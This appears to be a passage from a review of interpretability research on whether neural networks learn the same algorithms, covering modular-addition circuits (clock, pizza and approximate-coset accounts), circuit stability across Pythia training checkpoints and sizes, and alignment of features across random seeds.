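The combined account also explains why networks learn the standard representation more often than another four-dimensional representation. A complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the standard representation and 100 for the other.

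All the networks that Wu and colleagues examined had the features described in both earlier accounts, but only about half fitted the account that combines the two. Some of the others had a higher loss and seemed to have converged to a worse solution. Networks can therefore have the same features but combine them differently.

### A more abstract algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that the clock and pizza algorithms are two versions of a single method, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, the set of numbers that leave that remainder,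 and the cosets have only one number in common.

A network can narrow down the answer in a similar way even if the modulus has no factors. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the candidates with positive scores are:

- 0, 1 and 2 for k = 1
- 1, 4 and 5 for k = 2
- 1, 3 and 6 for k = 3

Only 1 appears in all three lists. McCracken and colleagues call such lists approximate cosets, because the members of each list are neighbours on the circle for its frequency but not strictly equivalent. The clock and pizza algorithms both produce lists like these, by different calculations.

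McCracken and colleagues prove that a number of random frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough to give the right answer a clear lead. As the theory predicts, the number of frequencies in trained MLPs, clocks and pizzas grew roughly logarithmically with the modulus. For a modulus of 66, which has several factors, networks of all kinds tended to learn frequencies that produce exact cosets. In networks with one to four layers, the researchers could also replace neurons with fitted sine waves, usually without losing accuracy, though later layers of transformers required a more complicated formula.

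MLPs with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings are an exception to the logarithmic rule. They learn every distinct frequency, which would be 29 for a modulus of 59, while other networks learn a few. Adding a layer or trainable embeddings removes the difference, but McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) also compares architectures on modular addition by deriving equations for the geometric shapes in which networks represent the numbers. It concludes that all the architectures studied use the same class of shapes, and that the networks in the clock and pizza study are therefore not a counterexample to universality.

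### Is the common description too general?

Any two networks that solve the same task fit the same description if it is vague enough, such as "they both add modulo 59". Méloux and colleagues found that a single small network can have hundreds of valid explanations, so it is not surprising that some description fits many networks. A shared description is informative only if it leads to predictions that could be wrong.

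The approximate remainder theorem makes such predictions about the number of frequencies, the preference for exact cosets and the shape of each neuron's response, so universality in modular addition is a substantive claim. But the description leaves out differences that affect behaviour. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, the pizza network failed completely for certain differences between the two inputs, while the clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. Predicting the effects of damage would therefore still require knowing which version a network uses.

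The case for one algorithm across all groups is weaker. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that every network trained to combine group elements uses exact or approximate cosets, but their experiments cover only modular addition. For shuffles, they rely on an account by Stander and colleagues that Wu and colleagues found incomplete. McCracken and colleagues also did not test groups in between, such as the polygon symmetries that Chughtai and colleagues had included.

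### Changing heads in Pythia

In language models, researchers usually know much less about the algorithm, so they compare circuits at a coarser level. For example, Merullo and colleagues recognised the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium by the functions of its heads. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) covers circuits for four tasks during the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using up to 154 saved versions of each model. The tasks were IOI, greater-than, subject–verb agreement, and choosing a pronoun that fits a name.

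Similar heads appeared at similar times in models of different sizes. Induction heads emerged in most models soon after 2 billion tokens of training, and name movers between 2 and 8 billion. However, individual heads sometimes changed function. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Late in training, head 5.9 stopped promoting the next item in a sequence, just as head 11.0 began promoting it more strongly. The model's performance on the tasks remained stable. Tigges and colleagues suggest that self-repair may have helped, but they did not test this.

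To check whether the IOI algorithm had changed along with the heads, they measured three of its steps in models with at least 160 million parameters. For each step, at each checkpoint, they identified the heads that performed it and compared the effect of ablating those heads with the effect of ablating every head that could have contributed. The identified heads generally accounted for more than half of the effect, and more than 70% in the final step. These shares stayed fairly steady after the circuit formed.

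This is good evidence that the model kept using the algorithm when individual heads changed. It is weaker evidence that nothing else changed, because up to half of the effect at some steps came from heads outside the description. Checkpoints from one training run are also not separately trained networks, since each starts from the previous one's weights.

The comparison between model sizes is more relevant to universality. The larger models used the same main steps, but some details differed. The circuit in Pythia-160M lacked the duplicate-token heads found in the larger models. Copy-suppression heads in Pythia help by making the wrong name less likely, unlike the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task.

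The components of a circuit also varied between checkpoints, especially in the smallest models, and the pronoun circuit changed considerably even late in training. Some of this variation may come from the search, since repeated searches of the same Pythia model can select different edges. The study covers only one model of each size, all from one family and trained on the same data. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks, which allow more possible solutions, may show less agreement.

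### Language models with different seeds

Comparing models that differ only in their random seed separates the effect of chance from that of size or data. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) does this for four small language models, measuring how their attention heads respond to small changes in the data. The large-scale pattern of responses was very similar across seeds, and most differences appeared later in training. This shows that the models organise text in similar ways, though they may still use different circuits for a given task.

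Evidence also suggests that separately trained networks learn similar neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) cites earlier work that found neurons with consistent meanings in independently trained GPT-2 models, and other work that matched learned features across models. Early attempts to match individual neurons directly had found little agreement. One neuron can respond to several unrelated things, so two models could have the same features but divide them differently among their neurons.

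*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes a more exact version of this idea, based on a two-layer transformer and Pythia-70M. Models trained from different seeds have features that point in different directions, but rotating one model's activations aligns its features with the other model's. For example, two models might both represent whether a noun is plural, but along different directions in the residual stream. A rotation can always align one direction with another, so the match is meaningful only if a single rotation aligns many features at once.

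If this holds for larger models, findings about activations should carry over between models after rotation more easily than findings about particular weights or components. A researcher could then rotate a direction that steers one model and use it to steer another, but would still have to find the second model's circuit separately. None of these language-model studies traces the same circuit in models with fundamentally different architectures, so the evidence that different architectures learn the same algorithm comes mainly from small networks trained on mathematical groups.
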